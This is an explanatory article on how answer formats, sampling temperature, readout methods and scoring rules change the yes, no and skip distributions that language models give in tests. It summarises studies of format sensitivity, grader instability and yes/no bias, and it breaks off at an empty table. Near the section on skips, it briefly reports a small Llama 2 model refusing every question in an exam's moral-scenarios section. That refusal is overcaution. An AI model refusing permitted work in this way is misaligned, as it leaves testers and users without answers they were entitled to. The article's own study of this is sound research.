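# How yes, no and skip formats shape the answers of language models

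## Questions, answer options and answer distributions

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When a person types a question into a chatbot, the model's continuation serves as the answer. Researchers also question these models systematically to measure their knowledge and to see which requests they refuse and which opinions their answers express. Many of these tests ask for a yes or a no, because short answers are easy to count. Each question has a particular wording and comes with a list of permitted answers in some order, sometimes a way to skip, and sometimes points for answering or skipping. Any of these can change how often the model answers yes.

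### One proposition, four formats

A tester can ask a model about banning private cars from city centres in four ways. The first is an open question, such as "What do you think of banning private cars from city centres?" The second is "Should cities ban private cars from their centres?" with only yes or no permitted, a format known as forced choice. The third adds "skip" to the permitted answers. The fourth keeps all three answers and includes a warning that a skip loses one point. The following counts, invented for illustration, are for 100 runs of each version.

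| Format (invented counts, 100 runs each) | Yes | No | Skip, or no clear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 35 | 10 | 55 |
| Yes or no | 70 | 30 | not available |
| Yes, no or skip | 40 | 12 | 48 |
| Yes, no or skip, minus one point for a skip | 62 | 26 | 12 |

Every row uses the same proposition and the same model. Each row is an answer distribution, meaning the shares of yes, no and skip. A reader who saw only the second row would conclude that the model favours the ban by more than two to one, while a reader who saw only the third would conclude that its most common response is to skip. Coverage is the share of questions or runs in which the model answers, here 52 percent in the third row and 88 percent in the fourth. The first row's answers are free text, so somebody has to sort them into yes, no and skip.

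*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) reports that a model required to name the single "best" album named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90 percent of runs at the lowest randomness setting tested. When the question was open-ended, that album usually came third or fourth.

### From next-token probabilities to varying replies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

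p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator chooses. Drawing a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. The computer appends the drawn token to the text and repeats the process. Many services discard the least likely tokens before each draw. Successive draws within a reply are not independent, because each token depends on the ones before it (*The Dice Roll Method*, 2026).

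With two tokens, "yes" and "no", the formula makes the odds of "yes" against "no" equal to exp((z_yes − z_no) / τ) at temperature τ. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 at temperature 1, so that the model answers yes in 90 percent of runs. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99 percent yes. Doubling it takes their square root, which gives 3 to 1, or 75 percent yes. "Yes" remains the more likely answer at each of these temperatures. As the temperature approaches zero, the model in principle always picks the most likely token.

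In the album experiment, the leading answer fell from 90 percent of runs at temperature 0.8 to 82 percent at 2.0. The two-token formula would give about 71 percent at 2.0. An exact match was unlikely because album titles run over several tokens and services often exclude low-probability tokens.

Temperature sometimes has almost no effect on a model's answers. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B read sentences containing "even" or "only" and rate, from 1 to 5, how able the person in the sentence was. They ran every prompt 20 times at temperature 1, and every rating for an "only" sentence was a 5. On a subset of the items, the ratings barely changed between temperatures 0 and 2. Raising the temperature spreads out the model's existing distribution, so it changes little when nearly all the probability is on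 one answer.

A tester cannot always control the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and related sampling settings. The tester can still repeat the question and count the answers, but only at the provider's chosen setting.

Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this gives randomness a second way in. If r stands for a reasoning text, then

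P(yes | prompt) = Σ_r P(r | prompt) · P(yes | prompt, r)

where the vertical bar means "given". Imagine that 70 percent of the reasoning texts lead to a near-certain yes and the other 30 percent to a near-certain no. The model then answers yes in 70 percent of runs, although at the moment of writing the final word it is never in doubt. The wavering happened earlier, in the reasoning.

### The option list is part of the condition

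The whole prompt is to the right of that vertical bar. The model receives the question, the permitted answers in their given order and any mention of points as one string of tokens, and it computes its scores from the whole string.

Adding a skip option can change the ratio of yes to no answers. In the softmax formula, that ratio depends only on the scores of yes and no. If those scores stayed the same, a 70 to 30 split would keep its proportions when skip was added, and 48 skips would leave about 36 yeses and 16 noes. The invented table has 40 and 12 instead. This is consistent with the formula, because adding the word "skip" changes the prompt, which changes the scores of yes and no.

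An irrelevant detail in the prompt can have a similar influence. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One version of the prompt showed the layout with a dummy question, whose options read "Option 1", "Option 2" and so on, and the sample answer C. With this prompt, Llama 2 70B picked C about 85 percent of the time, judged by its first-token probabilities, compared with 32 percent under a strict instruction without the dummy. When the researchers changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", the choices moved towards A and B.

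Answer options also affect numerical replies. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used a model to simulate people's replies to a retirement survey. When the model had to choose from a list of round numbers (0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100), its replies bunched at a few values. Allowing any number from 0 to 100 made the distribution smoother, but the average was too low in both formats.

### Two distributions behind one percentage

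A test result of 70 percent yes could describe a model's repeated answers to one question or its single answers to many questions. People often confuse the two.

The probability that a model answers yes to question i on any given run is p_i. If a model has p_i = 0.7 on each of 100 questions, its answer to any of them can change between runs. Another model might have p_i = 1 on 70 questions and p_i = 0 on the other 30, and so give the same answers on every run. Both models will produce about 70 yeses in a single run through the list.

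Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Wang applies it to test scores, but it works just as well if a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0:

total variance = variance of p_i across questions + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first term on the right measures how much the questions differ from each other, and the second measures how much the answers to a fixed question vary from run to run. With a yes share of 70 percent, the total is always 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but the split between the two terms varies. The last column below gives the chance that two runs of the same question agree, which is 1 minus twice the second term.

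| Invented model, 100 questions | Yes share | Variance across questions | Variance across runs | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent yes on every question | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Firm yes on 70, firm no on 30 | 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 100% |
| Firm yes on 60, firm no on 20, even odds on 20 | 70% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 90% |

So a second pass through the list is enough to distinguish the first two models. More passes also show which questions the model answers differently from one pass to the next.

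But repeating the same questions doesn't show how much a score depends on which questions were chosen. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if both models answer with perfect consistency, we can't conclude that the second is better, because a score of 50 would shift by about 5 points either way on a fresh sample of 100 questions. Yes shares vary in the same way. The firm model in the second row will give 70 yeses on this list every time, but could easily give 65 or 75 on another list of the same kind. A tester who cares about one proposition needs to run it many times, and a claim about a general lean towards yes also needs many questions.

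Neither distribution shows how people's answers would vary. Brousse and Radpour point out that repeated runs of one model scatter around a single fixed judgment, whereas differences between people reflect real differences in interpretation. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human participants on a large collection of psychology experiments. At temperature 1, repeated runs of GPT-5.2 showed 72 percent of the variability found among people, and runs of Claude Opus only 10 percent. One item gave the numbers 15, 39 and 35 as outputs of an unknown program and asked whether 41 was likely to be the next output. Only 18 percent of the 11 participants answered yes, but every run of every model did, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

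### Formatting sensitivity since 2023

Changes much smaller than altering the permitted answers can also affect results. The best-known evidence comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the prompt's typography, such as capital letters, colons and dashes, line breaks, and the numbering of options. With LLaMA-2-13B, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats reached 76 percentage points on one task.

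That figure is the extreme. The median spread was 7.5 points across their open models and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, whose maximum was 56. Even a spread near the median can change which of two models scores higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14 percent of the time. Rewording the instructions can also change how models rank, as it did in an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

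Later and larger models are less sensitive to format. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer models. On ten tasks, the average spread was 19.0 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. On individual tasks, the two large models still showed spreads of 8 to 10 points. Asking in several formats and taking the majority answer lowered their average spreads to 2.8 and 1.8 points. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, so these figures are better evidence of the trend than of current spreads.

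The same researchers also compared methods for making smaller models more robust. One of them, batch calibration, calculates the average probability of each answer over a batch of questions and corrects for it, to remove any built-in preference for one answer. It reduced the spread significantly in six of eight models, but did badly when 90 percent of the correct answers belonged to one class, because the correction pushes the answers towards an even split. Adjusting a 70 percent yes share to 50 could therefore introduce errors, since 70 percent of the propositions may be true.

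Researchers disagree about how much of this sensitivity comes from the models themselves and how much from the way their replies are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options on a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. When a second language model judged whether the written replies were correct, the standard deviation was 0.005. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which draws on 140,000 replies from four models, similarly found that whether a program could parse the reply accounted for much of the difference in accuracy between formats.

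This is good evidence that rigid scoring inflated some of the older numbers. We can conclude less from it about yes and no questions, because all these studies measure accuracy. On a list of 50 true and 50 false statements, a model scores 50 percent whether it always answers yes or always answers no. A change of format could therefore switch all of a model's answers from yes to no without changing its accuracy.

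### Where one answer stands for a judgment

Safety testers commonly send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four small models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, the label of the reply (refusal, partial help or full compliance) varied between runs for 18 to 28 percent of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single reply matched the verdict from many replies 90 percent of the time. Of the requests for copyrighted text, 89 percent were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. A single run is therefore fairly reliable for clear cases but unreliable for borderline ones, which presumably interest safety testers most.

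Most opinion surveys of language models force a choice from a list of options, and researchers disagree about how this affects the answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews three conflicting findings. One group found that models' choices drift towards random once one adjusts for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural leanings become stronger without the list, and a third found that results with and without the list are fairly consistent. It would therefore be rash to assume that a forced yes is the opinion a model would express in conversation.

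Automated graders are language models that mark the work of other models. A typical grading prompt, printed in *SENECA* (2026), asks whether a proposed answer means the same as the expected one and permits only yes or no, so the grader cannot signal a doubtful case. Running the grader several times would reveal some of the doubt, but people often run graders once, at temperature zero, assuming this makes them consistent. Ayyagari (2026) tested this assumption in *Pinned and Still Unstable* by running four graders ten times on identical pairs of answers at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. Ayyagari suspects rounding differences in the providers' hardware and the way servers batch requests, but did not isolate the cause. For the main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the changes mostly averaged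 out and the same models filled the top places of the ranking in all ten runs, but this averaging doesn't help a user who needs one verdict on a single answer.

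## How a reply is recorded as yes, no or skip

A language model produces probabilities and text, and a person or a program then turns that output into a recorded yes, no or skip. This step is the readout. Testers use six main readouts, which can give different answer distributions for the same model and question.

### Six readouts of one question

Suppose a tester repeats the question about banning private cars and allows only yes or no. At the start of the reply, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.20. All other tokens share the remaining 0.50.

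The first readout needs no written reply. The tester looks up the probabilities of the two answer tokens and divides each by their sum. With probabilities of 0.30 for yes and 0.20 for no, the result is 60 percent yes and 40 percent no. This leaves out the other half of the probability, which was on tokens such as "It", "While" and "I" that begin replies like "It depends on the city" and "I can't take a side on this". Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002 would also give 60 percent yes, so the percentage means little unless the tester also reports the sum.

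The second readout samples a one-word reply. At temperature 1, about 30 runs in 100 produce "Yes", 20 produce "No" and 50 produce something else. At temperature zero, all 100 runs produce "Yes" if no other token has a probability above 0.30.

The third method constrains the output to the permitted answers. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest (*Constrained Decoding*, 2026). When each answer is a single token, this gives the same 60 to 40 split as renormalising.

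The fourth lets the model reason before it answers, and the fifth asks it to state a distribution, such as "yes 55, no 25, skip 20". Both change the prompt or add text, so the original 0.30 and 0.20 don't determine their results.

The sixth method lets the model reply freely and classifies the text afterwards. Suppose that, of the 50 replies that open with some other word, 10 support the ban, 25 oppose it and 15 take neither side.

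| Readout (invented example, 100 runs) | Yes | No | Skip, or no clear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities, renormalised | 60 | 40 | not recorded |
| One-word reply at temperature 1 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Output constrained to yes or no | 60 | 40 | impossible |
| Free reply, classified afterwards | 40 | 45 | 15 |

The majority changes from yes to no in the last row because the replies against the ban often open with a qualification.

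### Choosing and constraining the answer tokens

Even the first readout requires deciding which tokens count as "yes". Most vocabularies contain several versions of the word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a readout that compared one token for "yes" with one for "no". They applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that answers questions about images. In 9,000 questions the model never produced either token, because its answers always began with a space and a capital letter. On one set of 3,000 questions, the readout recorded 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as yes, which raised the yes share from 45 to 76 percent. Jayakumar and Thilak could not establish whether any published result relied on this readout.

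Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different spellings avoids the problem. QSTN's *Response Generation & Parsing Tutorial (Without Inference)*, which documents software for giving questionnaires to language models, shows how to combine "Y", "Yes" and "Yeah" into one answer. The software can normalise the probabilities over all the tokens that the model's provider returns or only over the permitted answers. Providers often return probabilities for only the top 20 or so tokens, and some return none.

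Restricting a model to a list that includes longer answers can produce skips that it would hardly ever write otherwise. Suppose the permitted answers are "Yes", "No" and "No opinion", with the same starting probabilities as before. After "No", the model puts nearly all its probability on a comma, 0.02 on stopping and 0.01 on "opinion". The software forbids the comma and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, so "No opinion" makes up a third of the replies that begin with "No", or about 13 percent of all replies.

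*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes how repeated rescaling can produce a well-formed but wrong answer when a model puts little probability on the permitted tokens. In one example, a constrained model gave the wrong number, 27, a probability of 0.46. When it wrote an unconstrained draft first, it gave nearly all the probability to the correct number, 14. *Constrained Decoding* argues the opposite, that constraints generally improve answers by moving probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. This is a good argument for questions with a correct answer and a strict format. For an opinion question, though, the invalid outputs include hedges and refusals, which the tester may want to count.

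### Reasoning first and stated probabilities

In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) compared three ways of reading predictions from models that predict shoppers' behaviour. In one test, customers had taken up 19.9 percent of 2,000 coupon offers. The model's average probability of yes was 75.9 percent when the researchers renormalised the probabilities of "YES" and "NO", 21.3 percent after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning, and 22.2 percent when it output a number directly.

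The first readout still ranked customers slightly better. It scored a customer who used the coupon above one who did not in 69.7 percent of pairs, compared with 68.2 percent after reasoning. Renormalised probabilities also ranked better in 12 of the 13 comparisons across models and tasks. A readout can therefore put questions in roughly the right order while greatly overstating the share of yes answers.

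Reasoning also tends to make the final probabilities more extreme. For one model trained partly on written rationales, 87 percent of the probabilities after reasoning were below 0.02 or above 0.98. The models were specialised for retail, so the gaps may differ in size for general chatbots.

### First tokens against written answers

In the 2024 study where a sample answer drew Llama 2 towards option C, Wang and colleagues also measured how often the most probable first token disagreed with the model's written answer. They put 414 opinion questions to three Llama 2 chat models and three Mistral models, shuffling the options ten times. To sort the written answers, they trained a classifier on replies they had labelled by hand. The mismatch rate was 66.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

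Some replies opened with "Sure!" before giving an answer, and others were refusals. The smallest Llama refused about half of the questions, but refusals explained only part of the mismatch between first tokens and written answers. Telling the models to start with the option's letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six. On exam questions, the smallest Llama scored 41.0 percent by its written answers and 34.9 percent by its first tokens.

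These rates come from 2023 models, and newer evidence is mixed. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the ratings that models wrote for general statements with the probabilities they assigned to those ratings. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable answer for 95 to 99 percent of items, depending on the question, while OLMo, another open model, did so for as few as 58 percent. Some mismatches have technical causes, because a model writes a number token by token and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely number.

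The first word a model writes is a fairly safe guide to its answer when the model is told to begin with yes or no and the question is plain. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies about short moral stories from eight recent models and compared each opening word with a second model's reading of the whole sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions, and stronger judges sided with the opening word in about half of those conflicts. For negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", they conflicted in 31.3 percent of replies, because "yes" can mean either that it was wrong or that it wasn't.

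### Predicting people's survey answers

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared ways of reading a model's answer by how well they predicted what real people had said. They gave ten open models descriptions of participants in four American and German surveys, three about votes and one about social change, and asked how each person had answered. They generated 32 million responses with eight methods, including first-token probabilities, constrained choices, reasoning before a constrained choice, distributions stated by the model, and free text that the same model then classified.

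They scored individual predictions with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gave each answer option equal weight. Constrained choices scored 0.15 to 0.24 higher than first-token probabilities on the three voting surveys. On the fourth survey, the gain was 0.015 and not statistically significant. Overall, stated distributions best matched the shares of answers within groups of people. Reasoning did not consistently help.

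The order and labelling of the options also affected some readouts more than others. Among models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between answers to different versions of the option list was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 for constrained choices and 0.76 for classified free text, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a strong reason to avoid first-token probabilities for such work.

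The F1 comparison calls for more caution because part of the gap comes from invalid replies, which Ahnert and colleagues counted as wrong and which the token-based methods produced more often. The study also concerns predictions about other people, so a readout that predicts German voters well may not be the best one for finding out which answer a model gives on its own behalf.

### Bias scores with and without answer options

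*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compares answer formats on 360 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Half of the questions follow a passage that doesn't identify the right person, so the correct answer is "unknown". Three small models answered each version of each question ten times. In the closed format, they chose between a man, a woman and "unknown", with the options listed in all six orders. In the open format, they wrote freely, with and without an explanation, and another model classified the replies. The researchers also tested rating scales.

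For the ambiguous questions, the bias score in percentage points is

100 × (1 − u) × (2b − 1)

where u is the share of "unknown" answers and b is the share of stereotyped answers among the rest.

| Model | Bias, closed | Bias, open | "Unknown", closed | "Unknown", open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +16.4 | +1.4 | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.7 | +7.9 | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.8 | +9.2 | 79.0% | 66.3% |

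Mistral goes from the most biased model in the closed format to the least biased in the open one because nearly all its free replies fell into the "unknown" category. Solving the formula for b shows that about 72 percent of its substantive answers were stereotyped in the closed format and about 78 percent in the open one. The second figure rests on only about 90 replies, but it does not suggest that the stereotype weakened.

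Not all of those replies were justified expressions of doubt. The published totals imply that about 990 of Mistral's 3,600 open-format replies to the other questions also counted as "unknown", even though those passages identified the person. Merzlyakova and colleagues therefore describe the result as a reduction in measured bias, which may not mean that the underlying bias fell.

### Why skips are harder to record

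"Yes" and "no" are single words, but a skip can be worded in many ways. Its first token is rarely enough to identify it, because a token such as "I" can begin either "I don't know" or "I think so". Even a complete reply can be hard to classify. In some of the replies that Wang and colleagues collected, the model chose an option and then disclaimed any personal opinion. In others, it chose two options or explained why it could not answer.

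Even careful readers disagree about hedged replies. Huang and colleagues had people check 400 of their judge model's labels. When the people found a clear answer and the judge did not, the reply typically took a side but added a reservation, which the judge had labeled as a refusal to choose. The format also affects how many replies are decisive. In free sentences, 85 percent took a clear side, compared with 99 percent when the model had to open with yes or no and a program read only that word.

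A refusal on policy grounds may not reflect the model's view or knowledge. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of an exam, so it had no correct written answers there. Its first-token probabilities still yielded an answer to each question, so a tester who looked only at those would not have known that the model refused.

Format errors can also be mistaken for answers. Jayakumar and Thilak tried a parser that took the first "yes" or "no" in the text, and for one model it gave the same score as if every answer had been yes. A search for "no" would misread "There is no doubt that cities should do this". In Wang and colleagues' study, searching for an option's letter followed by a full stop classified only 55 percent of replies correctly, against 99 percent for their trained classifier. But in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM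 Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) found that a simple program that matched the words of each option did better than their trained classifiers. The quality of the matching rules evidently matters more than whether the classifier is a neural network, and researchers can check the rules against a hand-labelled sample.

Once a reply fails to give a clear answer, researchers treat it in very different ways.

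| Reply | Treatment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both sides or neither | Left out of the yes and no shares | Huang and colleagues |
| Hedge, refusal or off-topic text | All become "unknown" | Merzlyakova and colleagues |
| Two options, closed format | First option counts | Merzlyakova and colleagues |
| Two options, or none | Separate "none" category | Stroligo and colleagues |
| No valid option | Counts as a wrong prediction | Ahnert and colleagues |
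| Required data format broken | Missing value with an error flag | QSTN |

The way unclear replies are recorded can change the results substantially. With 30 yeses, 20 noes and 50 unclear replies, dropping the unclear ones gives 60 percent yes, counting them as skips gives 30 percent yes, and counting them as noes gives 30 percent yes and 70 percent no. If the prompt awards points for skipping, the tester must also decide whether a reply that doesn't explicitly skip, but is counted as a skip, earns them. Separate counts of explicit skips, hedges, refusals and unreadable replies let readers recalculate the percentages under a different rule.

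## Yes-bias and no-bias

People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Across ten studies, an average of 52 percent of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites a 1999 review by Jon Krosnick that puts the effect at around 10 percent.

A yes-bias is a surplus of yes answers that the content of the questions does not explain, and a no-bias is the same for no answers. The usual explanations for yes-bias in people are social: they want to seem agreeable, or they defer to whoever wrote the questionnaire. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) consider whether people instead default to "yes" because it is the more common reply in the language they hear. Language models can be used to test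 this because they learn from text. If the default came from the language itself, models should have a yes-bias too.

### Separating bias from ignorance

Bhatt and Ivanova use a simple score:

bias = (number of yes answers − number of no answers) / number of questions

The bias score runs from −1 for a model that always answers no to +1 for one that always answers yes. It measures bias correctly only if "yes" is the right answer to exactly half of the questions. On a list of 70 true and 30 false statements, a model that gets everything right scores +0.4. A model that wrongly rejects 20 of the true statements and gets the rest right scores 0 and looks unbiased.

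A yes to a question whose correct answer is yes is a hit, and a yes to a question whose correct answer is no is a false alarm. If h is the share of true statements that the model affirms and f is the share of false ones, then on a balanced list

bias = h + f − 1

accuracy = (1 + h − f) / 2

So bias depends on the sum of the two rates and accuracy on the difference between them.

| Invented model, 50 true and 50 false statements | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Bias |
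|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows most answers, no lean | 45 | 5 | 90% | 0 |
| Knows most answers, leans yes | 50 | 20 | 80% | +0.4 |
| Knows nothing, no lean | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| Knows nothing, leans yes | 40 | 40 | 50% | +0.6 |

The last two models have the same accuracy, and only the hits and false alarms reveal that one of them leans towards yes.

Opinion questions have no correct answers, but a tester can check for yes-bias or no-bias by asking each one in two opposite ways. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asks models whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, adds the two probabilities of a yes, and subtracts 1. A model with a consistent view answers yes to exactly one of the questions and scores 0, whatever that view is.

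### Legal texts in five phrasings

Braun tested five models on nine classification tasks with legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The tasks included deciding whether a sentence defines a term and whether a clause caps a party's liability. Each of the 7,595 questions came in five phrasings. In the neutral phrasing, the models chose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". The other four allowed only yes or no as an answer: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?"

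In English, replacing the neutral choice with the plain yes or no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. With "Do you agree?" the rise was 29 to 187 percent, and with "Don't you agree?" it was 21 to 148 percent. "No" also became more common under "Do you disagree?" in every model except Llama 3.3 70B, even though "no" means agreement there. Braun therefore concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

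There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. With the plain yes or no question, the change ranged from −24 to +220 percent in German and from −29 to +536 percent in Polish. The largest figure is for Gemma 2, which gave only 144 answers of this kind in the neutral format, so a modest shift produced a large percentage change.

Braun also published the correct and incorrect answers for each task. In the English tasks, the first label was the correct answer to 49.5 percent of the questions, so the bias score applies.

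| Model, English tasks | Rise in answers equivalent to "no" | Hits, neutral → yes/no | False alarms, neutral → yes/no | Bias in yes/no format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 190% | 97% → 82% | 75% → 37% | +0.18 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 203% | 88% → 69% | 71% → 9% | −0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 144% | 98% → 96% | 78% → 46% | +0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 86% → 69% | 19% → 6% | −0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 81% → 68% | 45% → 6% | −0.26 |

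These figures make the no-bias look much less general. Most of the models chose the first label far too often in the neutral format, so they had many false alarms that the yes or no format could reduce. In four of the five, false alarms fell by more than hits and accuracy improved, from 58 to 80 percent for Mistral. Two models still leaned towards yes in that format.

A large part of the shift comes from the liability cap task, where the neutral labels were "Cap" and "Uncapped". GPT-4o chose "Cap" for 1,226 of 1,246 clauses, but when asked whether the clause specified a cap, it answered yes only 214 times. Without this task, both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B answered yes in the yes-or-no format more often than they chose the first label in the neutral format. The pair of labels may have caused the difference.

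The result for "Do you disagree?" also depends on the comparison. Answering "no" to this question means choosing the first label, but Braun compares the number of noes with how often the models chose the second label in the neutral format. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first label in the neutral format, and all five answered "yes" more often than "no".

A fairer test combines "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", since a consistent model would answer yes to exactly one of them. GPT-4o answered yes 49 percent of the time across the two questions. The other four models answered yes 60 to 65 percent of the time, which is a yes-bias. Braun's data are strong evidence that phrasing changes the answers, but they don't establish a general no-bias.

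### World knowledge and two corrections

Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other half were versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. One dataset, COMPS, contains questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" The other, EWoK, gives a sentence of context and asks what it implies. For example, if Chao is making Yan's job easier, is Chao helping Yan? In both datasets, the correct answer is yes for half the questions and no for the other half. Bhatt and Ivanova compared the first-token probabilities of yes and no, each summed over the word's different spellings.

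The direction of the bias changed with the dataset and the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned towards yes on COMPS, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards no on EWoK. Adding an instruction and two worked examples, one answered yes and one answered no, moved MPT from a slight yes-bias to a no-bias on COMPS. Models in the same family always leaned the same way under the same conditions. The changes in direction across datasets and prompts give little support to the idea that language alone makes "yes" the default.

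Bhatt and Ivanova then tried two ways of correcting the bias, both of which adjust the logarithms of the probabilities. The no-context correction measures how likely the model is to produce each answer when it has seen nothing except a marker for the beginning of a text:

corrected score of yes = log p(yes | question) − log p(yes | no context)

corrected score of no = log p(no | question) − log p(no | no context)

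The answer with the higher corrected score is chosen. Suppose a model's log probabilities are −1.2 for yes and −1.6 for no after a question, and −6 and −9 without any context. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives corrected scores of 4.8 for yes and 7.4 for no. The answer changes to no because yes led by only 0.4 after the question but by 3 without context. Texts rarely begin with "Yes" or "No", so the probabilities without context may be a poor guide to how the model answers questions.

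The dataset correction uses the model's average scores on n questions from the same balanced set:

c = (1 / 2n) × [Σ log p(yes | question i) − Σ log p(no | question i)]

Subtracting c from every yes score and adding it to every no score makes the two averages equal. The paper's description reverses the signs, which would double the gap. If the averages are −1.0 for yes and −1.6 for no, c is 0.3. The question with scores of −1.2 and −1.6 then gets −1.5 and −1.3, so its answer changes to no. A question with scores of −0.5 and −2.0 gets −0.8 and −1.7, so its answer stays yes. The researchers fitted c on 80 percent of the questions and applied it to the other 20 percent, repeating this with different splits until c had been applied to every question.

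| Dataset and prompt | Bias removed, no-context correction | Bias removed, dataset correction |
|---|---|---|
| COMPS, question only | 151% | 102% |
| COMPS, with examples | 56% | 93% |
| EWoK, question only | 136% | 91% |
| EWoK, with examples | 208% | 106% |

A figure above 100 percent means the average bias changed direction. At 208 percent, the new bias is slightly larger than the original. The no-context correction also reduced average accuracy by 13 percent on COMPS and 6 percent on EWoK when the prompt contained only the question. The dataset correction raised average accuracy by 1 to 7 percent in all four conditions.

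*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), a follow-up with 12 newer open models, found a moderate no-bias across the models on four sets of yes or no questions. It again subtracted average scores, this time calculated from 100 balanced questions. This raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reading questions from 59 to 88 percent. Before the correction, the model had given the same answer to about 91 percent of the questions, so the bias had hidden much of its ability.

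These corrections rarely worked outside the conditions for which the researchers had calculated them. A transfer counted as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. The success rate was only 10 percent for transfers to another model in the same family, 10 percent for transfers to another prompt and 22 percent for transfers to another dataset. A tester therefore needs a new correction for each combination of model, prompt and dataset. Like batch calibration, both versions of the dataset correction rely on an even split of correct answers, which a tester cannot check for opinion questions.

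### Noes to unfamiliar questions

Models may have a no-bias partly because they answer no when they don't know. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted questions from seven datasets by whether a model knew the answer, had it wrong or said it didn't know. They then asked the same questions in two formats, one that allowed only yes or no and one that offered two options with the same meaning but without those words.

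For each format, they subtracted accuracy on questions whose correct answer was yes from accuracy on those whose correct answer was no. The result, Δ, equals 1 − h − f, which is the bias score with its sign reversed. Their negative bias score compares the formats:

negative bias score = ½ × (Δ in the yes/no format − Δ in the other format)

This measure is positive if the model leans further towards the negative answer when it has to write the word "no". The table below instead gives average ordinary bias scores, so negative numbers mean a lean towards no.

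| Model | Known facts, other format | Known facts, yes/no | Unknown facts, other format | Unknown facts, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
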